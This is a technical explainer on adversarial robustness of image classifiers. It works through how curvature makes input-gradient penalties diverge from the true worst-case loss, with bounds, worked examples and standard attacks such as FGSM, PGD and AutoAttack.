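# Curvature and the gap between gradient penalties and worst-case loss in adversarial robustness

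## The worst-case loss and the gradient penalty that approximates it

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. Image classifiers are the usual test case, because a network that labels almost every test photograph correctly can get nearly all of them wrong after pixel changes that a person would barely notice. The altered images are called adversarial examples. A natural defence is to train the network on the highest loss an attacker could cause near each image. Finding that loss takes a lot of computation, so a faster method replaces it with the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the loss's gradient with respect to the input. The replacement is exact when the loss is linear in the input over the attacker's whole range. Neural network losses are not linear, and the error in the approximation depends on how much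 they curve.

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072 because each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the cross-entropy loss ℓ(x) is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.105, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The input gradient ∇ℓ(x) is the derivative of this loss with respect to x, with the network's weights held fixed. Each of its d entries is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding number in x increases.

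The attacker may add a perturbation δ to the input as long as its size stays within a perturbation radius ε. Size here means a norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length. The worst-case loss, also known as the robust loss, is the highest loss within reach:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this quantity the training objective. With θ for the weights and E for the average over the data, the aim is

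min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ; θ) ]

Adversarial training is a practical way to reduce the worst-case loss. At each training step, an attack searches for a perturbation δ of each image that gives a high loss, and the optimiser then updates the weights on the attacked images. Because of this search, each step takes several times more computation than a step of ordinary training.

The radii are set by convention. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, fixed them at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. An 8-bit colour channel has 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) therefore lets the attacker shift every channel of every pixel by up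 to eight levels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than one level, since the stored image discards them.

Two conversions help when comparing figures from different papers. First, many ImageNet networks rescale the pixels before the first layer, so the radius must be rescaled too. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) divides 4/255 by the pixels' standard deviation of 0.225, which gives about 0.07. Second, a perturbation that is tiny in each coordinate can have a large Euclidean length. Changing all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, more than three times the standard ℓ2 radius.

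### The first-order estimate

Close to x, calculus replaces the loss with its tangent plane, ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·δ, and maximising a plane over a ball is easy. An ℓ∞ attacker can move each coordinate by up to ε independently of the others. The best choice is +ε wherever the gradient entry is positive and −ε wherever it is negative, so each coordinate adds ε times the absolute value of its entry, and the total rise is ε times the sum of the absolute entries. That sum is the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ2 attacker has a single length to spend, does best by moving straight along the gradient, and gains ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. In general the rise is ε times the dual norm, which is the largest value of ∇ℓ(x)·u over all u of size at most one. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With ‖·‖* for the dual norm, the first-order estimate is

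worst-case loss ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖*

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove the general version in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, and Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) write out the ℓ∞ case with the ℓ1 norm in *SOAR*.

Suppose an image has three pixels, an input gradient of (3, −1, 0.5) and a clean loss of 0.105, and the ℓ∞ radius is 8/255. The attacker adds 8/255 to pixels one and three and subtracts it from pixel two. The gradient's ℓ1 norm is 4.5, so the estimated rise in loss is 4.5 × 8/255 ≈ 0.141 and the estimated worst-case loss is about 0.246. By this estimate, the probability of the correct class drops from 0.90 to 0.78. A real image has thousands of coordinates, each adding a small amount to the loss, which is why radii that look harmless raise it so much.

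The term ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖* is the gradient penalty. Adding it to the training loss removes the inner search, because backpropagation computes the gradient directly and a further pass computes the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five network passes per batch for this method, compared with eight for adversarial training with a three-step attack and two for ordinary training. The form of the penalty varies between papers. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) penalises the squared norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use a weight of ε/2 because they compare the penalty with training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, where only half the loss comes from the attack.

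For the Swin-B vision transformer on ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average ℓ1 gradient norm of 3,892 after standard training and 37 after adversarial training. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the estimated rise in loss for the standard model is about 61 if the norms refer to raw pixels and about 271 if they refer to rescaled ones. Both are far more than an attacker needs, so the accuracy of the estimate hardly matters for a typical image. For the adversarially trained model, the estimated rise is 0.6 or 2.6, which is close to the loss that separates right answers from wrong ones. The accuracy of the estimate therefore starts to matter when gradients are small, as the penalty is meant to make them.

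### What the estimate leaves out

The remainder is the difference between the true loss at the perturbed input and its first-order estimate:

R(x, δ) = ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·δ

*Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) gives an exact expression for the remainder in an appendix. The expression takes the difference between the input gradient at each point on the straight line from x to x + δ and the gradient at x, then adds up the effect of these differences along δ. If the gradient never changes, the remainder is zero. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖²/2 in absolute value, so it can grow with the square of the radius, while the gradient term grows linearly. The rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves is the input-space curvature. It differs from the better-known "sharpness" of the loss, which researchers usually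 define by varying the weights, as Poschl (2025) notes in *The Curvature Rate λ*.

The gap between the true worst-case loss and the first-order estimate can never exceed the largest absolute remainder within the radius. If that remainder is small, the gradient penalty is a faithful stand-in for the worst-case loss, and if it is large, a low penalty guarantees nothing. Finlay and Oberman turn this into a condition for a single image. They use a loss whose sign settles the prediction: the highest wrong score minus the correct score, which is the negative of the margin. With ω(ε) for the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed its first-order estimate, no perturbation within ε can change the prediction as long as

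margin > ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + ω(ε)

Suppose the margin is 1, the dual norm is 10 and the radius is 8/255. The gradient term is then 0.31, and the image is safe if ω(ε) stays below 0.69. If training with a gradient penalty cuts the dual norm from 10 to 1, the gradient term shrinks to 0.03, but the guarantee no longer holds if ω(ε) has grown past 0.97. The penalty does not directly limit ω(ε). In practice nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly for a large network, and Finlay and Oberman estimate it from samples, so their condition is a heuristic rather than a certificate.

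The estimate can be too low or too high. In logistic regression, the score s is a weighted sum of the inputs and the loss is log(1 + e^−s). Suppose s = 2 on the clean input and the absolute weights sum to 50, so an attacker with a radius of 8/255 can lower s by 1.57. The clean loss is 0.127 and the estimated worst-case loss is 0.314, but the true worst-case loss is 0.50. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the estimate can be too high only if the scores are nonlinear in the input. If the score in this example stopped falling a quarter of the way to the attack radius, the gradient at x and the estimate would stay the same, but the true worst-case loss would be only 0.18.

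Ma and colleagues give a more extreme case, with squared error in place of cross-entropy. They consider a linear model with many inputs, only one of which varies in the data. Gradient descent fits the weight on that input perfectly and leaves the others at their random starting values, since the data produce no gradient for them. The loss and its input gradient are then zero at every data point, so the first-order estimate of the attacker's gain is zero. But an attacker who perturbs the unused inputs can cause a loss of half of ε² times the squared ℓ1 norm of the leftover weights, all of which lies in the remainder that the first-order estimate omits. With 3,072 inputs, leftover weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a radius of 8/255, that loss is about 0.30.

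Researchers disagree on how much of this carries over to trained networks at ordinary radii. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may dominate at any finite radius, but report that the first-order term dominated in their experiments, where average gradient norms closely tracked average vulnerability. These averages could still hide many images with large remainders. In contrast, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image towards its gradient-based adversarial example crossed more of a network's linear pieces than a path in a random direction. This is not conclusive, since a path can cross many pieces without the slope changing much. Mądry and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the first-order term can be misleading. Some of the adversarial perturbations they found had a negative inner product with the gradient,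 so the linear approximation of the loss at x decreases in the direction where the attack succeeds.

### Attacks that rely on the estimate and attacks that do not

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the attack that corresponds to the first-order estimate. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by linearising the loss. It takes one step to x + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x)), the corner of the ℓ∞ ball where the linearised loss is highest. If the loss is linear, no attack within the radius can do better. FGSM is also optimal for logistic regression, because the loss, though curved, depends on the input only through one linear score. At a radius of 0.25, it raised a logistic regression model's error rate on handwritten threes and sevens from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues took FGSM's success against deep networks as evidence that those networks are also close to linear.

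Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses a sequence of gradients instead of one. It often starts from a random point in the ball, takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, moves the result back inside the ball if it has left, and repeats with the gradient at the new point. PGD can therefore change direction as the gradient changes. Ma and colleagues tested a wide residual network with standard training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It classified 95.79% of clean images correctly, 44.77% after FGSM and 0.03% after 20 steps of PGD. FGSM finds the worst case when the loss is linear, so the further drop in accuracy under PGD comes from the loss's nonlinearity. The first-order estimate alone would make this network look moderately robust.

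PGD is a search, so it can miss the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that better maxima are at least hard for gradient methods to find. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many failures to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. The paper's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that start with a step of 2ε and halve it when progress stalls. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a ratio of score differences that doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third,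 FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes 5,000 queries to the network and uses no gradients. On more than 50 published defences, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, by more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers report accuracy under a stated attack and radius, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it has since become the standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is typical of current practice. It reports results for FGSM and for PGD with 20 and 100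 steps at 8/255, then for AutoAttack. RobustBench also ranks models by AutoAttack, but excludes those whose input gradients are zero by design, because gradient masking can defeat gradient-based attacks even when adversarial examples remain nearby. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from that leaderboard at the usual radii. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in ℓ∞ reached 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, compared with an average of 53.44% for the 98 models in that category.

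## When the second-order term outweighs the gradient

PGD beats FGSM on ordinary networks because their loss is curved, and the second-order term of the Taylor expansion gives the simplest measure of how much the curvature matters at a given radius. Write g for the input gradient at x and H for the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Row i, column j of H holds the rate at which the i-th gradient entry changes as the j-th input coordinate increases. The quadratic model of the loss keeps g and H and drops everything of higher order:

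ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½δᵀHδ

The last term approximates the remainder. It is positive in directions where the loss curves upwards and negative where it curves downwards. Under this model, the attacker's gain is the largest value of g·δ + ½δᵀHδ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The gradient penalty ε‖g‖* estimates that gain without using H.

### Bounds on the attacker's gain

Let M be the largest value of uᵀHu over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, in the same norm that limits the attacker. M is never negative, because u = 0 gives zero. In the ℓ2 norm, M is the largest eigenvalue of H, or zero if every eigenvalue is negative. The gain then satisfies

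½ε²M ≤ gain ≤ ε‖g‖* + ½ε²M

The upper bound comes from maximising the two terms separately, since no δ can do better than reach both maxima at once. By the definition of the dual norm, g·δ is at most ε‖g‖* for any allowed δ. Any allowed δ can be written as εu with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, so δᵀHδ = ε²uᵀHu ≤ ε²M.

The lower bound holds because the attacker can move in either of two opposite directions. Let u be a unit vector with uᵀHu = M. The quadratic term is ½ε²M at both εu and −εu, while the linear term is εg·u at the first and −εg·u at the second. The attacker chooses the point where the linear term is zero or positive and gains ½ε²M + ε|g·u|, which is at least ½ε²M.

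The lower bound does not depend on the gradient, so a penalty could drive g to zero at every training image and the attacker would still gain ½ε²M. The linear regression of Ma and colleagues is an example, where M for the ℓ∞ norm equals the squared ℓ1 norm of the leftover weights.

Logistic regression reaches the upper bound instead. Ma and colleagues show that, with weights w and a probability p for the correct class, the gradient has size (1 − p) times that of w and the Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ. The first- and second-order terms both depend on δ only through w·δ, so one perturbation maximises both. In the earlier logistic example, the second-order term adds 0.129 to the first-order estimate of 0.314, which closes about two thirds of the gap to the true worst-case loss of 0.50.

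### The crossover radius

The gradient term grows in proportion to ε and the second-order term in proportion to ε². They are equal when ε‖g‖* = ½ε²M, which gives the crossover radius

ε_c = 2‖g‖*/M

Dividing the two bounds by ε‖g‖* shows that the true gain is between ε/ε_c and 1 + ε/ε_c times the penalty's estimate, where ε_c is the crossover radius. At a tenth of the crossover radius, the gain therefore exceeds the estimate by at most 10%. At ten times the crossover radius, it is between ten and eleven times the estimate.

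In an extreme ℓ2 example, the input has two coordinates, with g = (0.1, 0), H = diag(0, 50) and ε = 0.1. The loss slopes gently along the first coordinate and curves sharply along the second, where its slope at x is zero. The gradient term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the second-order term is ½ × 0.01 × 50 = 0.25, so the gain lies between 0.25 and 0.26. Maximizing the quadratic model exactly gives 0.2501, about 25 times the penalty's estimate. The two terms are equal at the crossover radius, 2 × 0.1/50 = 0.004.

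In the exact solution, the attacker's best move up to a radius of 0.002 is straight along the gradient, and the first-order estimate is exact. Beyond that radius, the attacker keeps the first coordinate at 0.002 and uses the rest of the budget on the second. A single gradient step never finds this move, and neither does PGD started exactly at x, because the gradient has no second component anywhere on the first axis. Starting PGD from a random point fixes this, since any displacement in the second coordinate produces a gradient that pushes the attack further in the same direction.

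Halving the gradient in this example halves the crossover radius and leaves the gain at ε = 0.1 almost unchanged. The effect may be more favorable in real training, because a gradient penalty can also lower M. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) splits the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss into two parts. One comes from the curvature of the softmax loss and is quadratic in the slopes of the network's scores. The other comes from the curvature of the scores themselves. If the scores are nearly linear in the input, the softmax part dominates, and halving their slopes at a given confidence halves the gradient but divides M by four, so the crossover radius doubles. In logistic regression the crossover radius is 2/(p‖w‖*), which grows as the weights shrink. A gradient penalty does not directly reduce the part of M that comes from the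 curvature of the scores.

Srinivas and colleagues also define a normalised curvature, the spectral norm of H (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) divided by the ℓ2 norm of g. Two divided by this curvature is the ℓ2 crossover radius when that eigenvalue is positive, and a lower limit on it otherwise. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, they measured average curvatures of about 271 after standard training and 64 after adversarial training. These correspond to radii of roughly 0.007 and 0.03, while their attacks used radii from 0.05 to 0.2. A few sharply curved images can raise an average considerably, so the typical crossover radius may be larger.

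### Negative curvature

The penalty can also overestimate the rise in loss. Suppose g = (1, 0), H = diag(−20, 0) and ε = 0.1. The predicted rise is 0.1, but the loss changes by δ₁ − 10δ₁², which peaks at 0.025 when δ₁ = 0.05, halfway to the edge of the ball. The estimate is four times this maximum, even though M is zero and the crossover radius is infinite.

The gradient penalty can overestimate the worst-case gain only if two conditions hold. First, the loss must curve downwards along the step that maximizes the first-order estimate, which in ℓ∞ is the FGSM step. If the curvature along that step is zero or positive, the attacker can take the step and gain at least ε‖g‖*. Second, the radius must be below the crossover radius, because beyond it the lower bound ½ε²M exceeds the penalty. Changing H in the example to diag(−20, 20) sets M to 20 and lowers the crossover radius to 0.1. At ε = 0.1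 the attacker moves mostly along the second coordinate and gains 0.1125, so the penalty slightly underestimates the gain even though the downward curvature along the gradient is unchanged.

Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so any downward curvature in the loss must come from how the scores vary with the input, as when a rival class's score rises steeply near the image and then levels off. In a network trained with a gradient penalty, overestimating the worst-case loss doesn't harm robustness, but it may reduce accuracy by penalising slopes that an attacker could not exploit.

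### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

The bounds so far fix the radius and ask how far the loss can rise. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, fix the rise and ask how far the attacker must go. Their Theorem 1 has these premises:

- There are two classes, and the classifier is right about x exactly when the loss is at most a threshold t. For the logarithmic loss, t is log 2, the loss at a probability of one half.
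- The classifier is right about x, so the loss gap c = t − ℓ(x) is zero or positive.
- The quadratic model holds exactly over the distances in question.
- The largest eigenvalue of H, written ν, is zero or positive, and u is its unit eigenvector. In the ℓ2 norm, ν is the same as M.

Let r* be the shortest perturbation, in ℓ2 length, that raises the modelled loss to t. The theorem places its length between two values:

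(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

The proof inverts the two-sided bound. At distance α the loss can rise by at most α‖g‖ + ½να², so this quantity must reach c before any perturbation can fool the classifier. Solving the quadratic for α gives the left side. For the right side, the attacker moves along u or −u, whichever raises the loss more, and gains α|g·u| + ½να². Moving far enough for this gain to equal c fools the classifier, so r* can't exceed that distance.

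If the loss gap in the worked example is 0.25, the first-order estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example is c/‖g‖ = 2.5. The theorem's lower bound is (0.1/50)(√2501 − 1) ≈ 0.098. The gradient has no component along u, so the upper bound takes its limiting value √(2c/ν) = 0.1. The exact distance is 0.09998, so the first-order estimate is about 25 times too large.

The lower bound is easier to read in terms of the first-order distance D = c/‖g‖ and the crossover radius ε_c:

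(ε_c/2)(√(1 + 4D/ε_c) − 1)

When D is much smaller than ε_c, this distance is close to D and the gradient alone determines robustness. When D is much larger, the distance is close to √(Dε_c) = √(2c/ν), which does not depend on the gradient, so shrinking the gradient further barely moves the nearest adversarial example. Only a larger loss gap or a smaller curvature helps, and doubling the distance requires quadrupling the loss gap or cutting the curvature to a quarter.

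Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give simplified bounds without square roots. The lower bound is c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³ and the upper bound is c/|g·u|. The lower bound is positive only if D is less than a quarter of the crossover radius, where curvature hardly matters. In the worked example, the lower bound is about −6,248 and the upper bound is infinite.

The gap between the theorem's two bounds depends on the angle between g and u, and the bounds coincide when the vectors are parallel. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and the top eigenvector for a network with standard training, and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.02. If D equals the crossover radius, a cosine of 0.43 puts the bounds at 0.62 and 0.81 of that radius,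 and 0.90 puts them at 0.62 and 0.65. The softmax part of the Hessian probably explains the alignment. With two classes and linear scores, the gradient and the top eigenvector are both parallel to the gradient of the score difference, so alignment should improve as the scores become more linear.

The premise that the quadratic model holds is the most demanding one, and very confident networks or networks built from piecewise-linear units can violate it. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a lower bound without it. They work with the margin of a two-class classifier whose scores have continuous second derivatives. For any radius R, let K be the largest operator norm of the margin's Hessian anywhere in the ball of radius R around x. Any perturbation that flips the prediction is then at least as long as the smaller of R and

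margin / (‖∇margin‖* + ½RK)

and the best bound comes from choosing R to make that smaller value as large as possible. If K is the same at every radius, this gives the theorem's lower bound with K in place of ν and the margin in place of the loss gap. With a margin of 0.25, a gradient norm of 0.1 and K = 50, it gives the same 0.098.

The result holds in any ℓp norm, but K is hard to use. It is a maximum over a whole ball, which nobody can search exhaustively for a deep network. It also treats downward and upward curvature alike, although only one of them helps the attacker. For training, Mustafa and colleagues replace K with the norm of the Hessian at x itself. This assumes that the margin is locally close to quadratic, an assumption the proof avoided.

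Srinivas and colleagues drop the quadratic model differently, by assuming that the normalised curvature stays below some constant at every input. The gradient can then grow at most exponentially with distance, and they bound the change in loss by the gradient term multiplied by 1 + s·eˢ, where s is the perturbation's length times that constant. At the crossover radius, where s = 2, the multiplier is about 16, compared with at most 2 under the quadratic model. At three times that distance it is about 2,400. The assumption also fails at any strict minimum of the loss where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is not. The bound supports their claim that small gradients aren't enough without low curvature, but it can't certify a network much beyond the crossover radius.

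### The ℓ∞ norm and the number of pixels

For an ℓ2 attacker on the quadratic model, M is an eigenvalue and standard methods find the best perturbation efficiently. An ℓ∞ attacker must maximise the same function over a cube. *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (2023) restates the known results for minimising a quadratic function when each variable has a lower and an upper limit. The problem takes polynomial time if the matrix has no negative eigenvalue and is NP-hard otherwise. Because the attacker maximises, the problem takes polynomial time if the loss bends upwards in no direction and is NP-hard in general if it bends upwards in any direction.

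Computing M in ℓ∞ is NP-hard for the same reason. If H has no negative eigenvalue, uᵀHu reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube, and the cube for a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 corners. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, notes that max-cut is a special case of this problem. Max-cut means dividing the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The survey also describes Nesterov's 1998 guarantee that, for such matrices, a semidefinite program (a type of convex optimisation problem) gives an upper limit on the maximum, and the true maximum is at least 2/π, or about 64%, of that limit.

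In principle, then, M can be estimated to within a factor of 1.57 when H has no negative eigenvalue. Ma and colleagues rule out semidefinite programs for training because the programs need the full Hessian, which has over nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, and are too slow to run inside a training loop. Two cruder bounds take less computation. Every corner of the cube is √d from its centre, so M is at most d times the largest eigenvalue. Averaging uᵀHu over all the corners gives the sum of the eigenvalues, so M is at least that sum. Many small positive eigenvalues can therefore add up under ℓ∞, whereas only the largest one matters under ℓ2.

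The factor d matters a lot in practice. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a gradient of ℓ2 length 0.5 and a Hessian with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 2, whose unit eigenvector v is parallel to g. If v is spread over all 3,072 coordinates like a Gaussian random vector, its ℓ1 norm is about √(2d/π) ≈ 44.2. The attacker's best corner of the cube matches the signs of v, so M is 2 × 44.2² ≈ 3,911 and the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 0.5 × 44.2 ≈ 22.1. The table compares these values with those for an ℓ2 attack on the same loss, and for an ℓ∞ attack when v and g lie entirely on one coordinate.

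| | ℓ2, ε = 0.5, v spread out | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, v spread out | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, v on one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient term | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.016 |
| Second-order term | 0.25 | 1.92 | 0.001 |
| Crossover radius | 0.5 | 2.9/255 | 127.5/255 |

For the ℓ2 attacker, the second-order term equals the gradient term at the benchmark radius, so the penalty accounts for half the gain. For the ℓ∞ attacker, the second-order term is about 2.8 times the gradient term at that radius, and the penalty accounts for about a quarter of the gain. The Hessian and gradient are the same in both cases. When v and g are concentrated on a single coordinate, curvature hardly matters at 8/255.

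When the top eigenvector is spread across the coordinates, the gradient term grows as √d and the second-order term as d, so the crossover radius shrinks as 1/√d. A 224 by 224 image with three colour channels has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, so its crossover radius would be seven times smaller, about 0.4/255. This assumes that the ℓ2 gradient norm and the top eigenvalue are the same at both sizes, but either could differ in trained networks.

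Ma and colleagues replace the cube with an ℓ2 ball of radius √d·ε that encloses it, because the maximum is easier to bound there. In the spread-out example, this raises the gradient term from 0.69 to 0.87 and the second-order term from 1.92 to 3.02, so the total is about 49% too high. To measure the gap on a real network, they ran PGD in both regions at 8/255. Before they trained the network with their second-order method, the loss reached 76.0 in the cube and 112.1 in the ball. Afterwards it reached 7.0 and 20.2. The loss in the ball therefore went from about 1.5 times the loss in the cube to about 2.9 times, so a regulariser built on the ball increasingly penalises losses that no ℓ∞ attacker can cause. These ratios are rough because PGD gives only lower bounds on both maxima.

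### Squared gradient penalties and a softer attack

Finlay and Oberman show that, if curvature has a known limit, a penalty on the squared gradient norm can bound a form of the worst-case loss. Their Proposition 3.1 replaces the hard radius with a price. The attacker may choose a perturbation of any size r but pays r²/(2τ) for it, where a larger τ means a cheaper attack. Suppose that uᵀHu is at most C at every input and for every u of size one. The loss then rises by at most r‖g‖* + ½Cr², and the attacker's net gain is at most

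r‖g‖* − ½(1/τ − C)r²

If τ is less than 1/C, this is a downward parabola in r. It peaks at r = τ‖g‖*/(1 − τC), and its height there is (λ/2)‖g‖*², with

λ = τ/(1 − τC)

Training on the ordinary loss plus (λ/2)‖g‖*² minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss with a penalty on perturbation size. If τ is 1/C or more, the curvature term can match or exceed the penalty, and the bound is infinite.

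Finlay and Oberman print this value of λ, but their text gives the largest remainder at distance r as Cr² instead of ½Cr². With Cr², the same steps lead to τ/(1 − 2τC) and the stricter condition τ < 1/(2C). The printed value follows from ½Cr², the remainder given by Taylor's theorem, so the proposition is correct and only the intermediate expression is wrong.

They add that nobody needs to know τ or C because both are absorbed into λ. This is convenient for training, but it hides which attack the penalty covers. Solving for τ gives τ = λ/(1 + λC), so as the network becomes more curved, a given λ protects against a weaker attack, one that penalizes perturbations more heavily. With λ = 1, one of the two weights in their experiments, τ is 1 for a linear loss and about 0.02 when C is 50.

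The bound also converts back to a hard radius. Within ε the attacker pays at most ε²/(2τ), so the loss rises by at most

(λ/2)‖g‖*² + ε²/(2λ) + ½Cε²

The sum of the first two terms is smallest when λ = ε/‖g‖*, where it equals ε‖g‖*. The total then becomes the upper bound on the gain given at the start, with C in place of M. In the two-coordinate example, ε and ‖g‖ are both 0.1, so the best λ is 1. The bound is then 0.26, of which curvature contributes 0.25, and no choice of λ reduces that part.

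## Why derivatives at the data point can mislead: saturated losses and kinked networks

The bounds on the attacker's gain rely on the assumption that the gradient g and the Hessian H at the data point accurately describe the loss out to the perturbation radius. This assumption fails in two common situations. A very confident classifier has a loss so close to zero that g and H nearly vanish, even if the loss climbs steeply a short distance away. A network made of piecewise-linear units can be exactly linear around the data point and bend sharply just beyond it. In either case, a model can have a small gradient and a small Hessian at the data point and still have an adversarial example nearby.

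### The two parts of the Hessian

The chain rule separates these situations, because it splits the Hessian into the two parts that Srinivas and colleagues distinguish, one from the softmax loss and one from the scores. Let z(x) be the vector of raw scores and J its Jacobian, the matrix whose row k is the input gradient of score k. Let p be the vector of softmax probabilities, and y the vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Then

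∇ℓ = Jᵀ(p − y)

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ

The first part of H is the Gauss–Newton term. Its middle matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ, is the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores. The second part is the sum of the Hessians of the scores, each weighted by the error in that class's probability. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024), a paper about a training algorithm, gives the same split for derivatives with respect to the weights and notes that the Gauss–Newton term has no negative eigenvalues for cross-entropy or squared error.

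Both parts shrink as the classifier becomes confident. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) proves that the eigenvalues of diag(p) − ppᵀ lie between zero and the largest value of 2pₖ(1 − pₖ). That limit is about 0.0002 when the correct class has a probability of 0.9999. The absolute errors |pₖ − yₖ|, which weight the scores' Hessians and set the size of the gradient, also add up to 0.0002. At such a point the loss has almost no slope or curvature unless the scores are extremely steep or curved.

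The second part is zero in a ReLU network, whose units output max(0, u) for an input u. The network's scores are piecewise linear in its input, so their Hessians are zero wherever they exist. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) points out that the input Hessian of the loss then exactly equals its Gauss–Newton form. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula. By this formula, H for a CIFAR-10 image is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, because there are ten classes and their probabilities sum to one.

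Singla and colleagues also proved that, with many classes and a predicted probability close to one, H has approximately rank one and its main eigenvector is nearly parallel to the gradient. They computed maps of the most influential pixels for 1,000 ImageNet images, with and without the Hessian. The maps nearly matched when the network was confident and differed when it was not. For a confident ReLU network, then, the Hessian at x adds little information about which direction raises the loss most. It also adds little about how far the loss can rise, as a linear classifier shows.

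### A saturated loss

Take a linear classifier with two classes and loss log(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the margin by at most Δ = ε‖w‖₁, where w is the vector of weights. The loss only ever falls as the margin grows, so the exact worst case replaces m by m − Δ:

worst-case loss = log(1 + e^−(m − Δ))

Suppose the margin is m = 10 and the attacker can reduce it by Δ = 12, to −2. The clean loss is 0.000045, and the loss at −2 is 2.13. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −0.000045 at m = 10, so the gradient penalty is 12 × 0.000045 ≈ 0.0005 and the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss is 0.0006. The second-order term adds 0.0033, which brings the estimate to 0.004, still about 550 times too small.

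The crossover radius here is a sixth of the attack radius, so the gradient term alone is clearly not enough. But the crossover radius doesn't show that the quadratic model also fails, and by a much larger factor.

Adding more terms does not reliably help. The fifth-order Taylor sum is 0.15, and the tenth-order sum is 2.54, which overshoots the true value. The loss is smooth for real margins, but it has singularities at the complex margins ±πi, where 1 + e^−m is zero. A Taylor series converges only as far as the nearest singularity, which is √(100 + π²) ≈ 10.5 away from m = 10. The attacker moves the margin by 12, so the series diverges and its later terms grow without limit.

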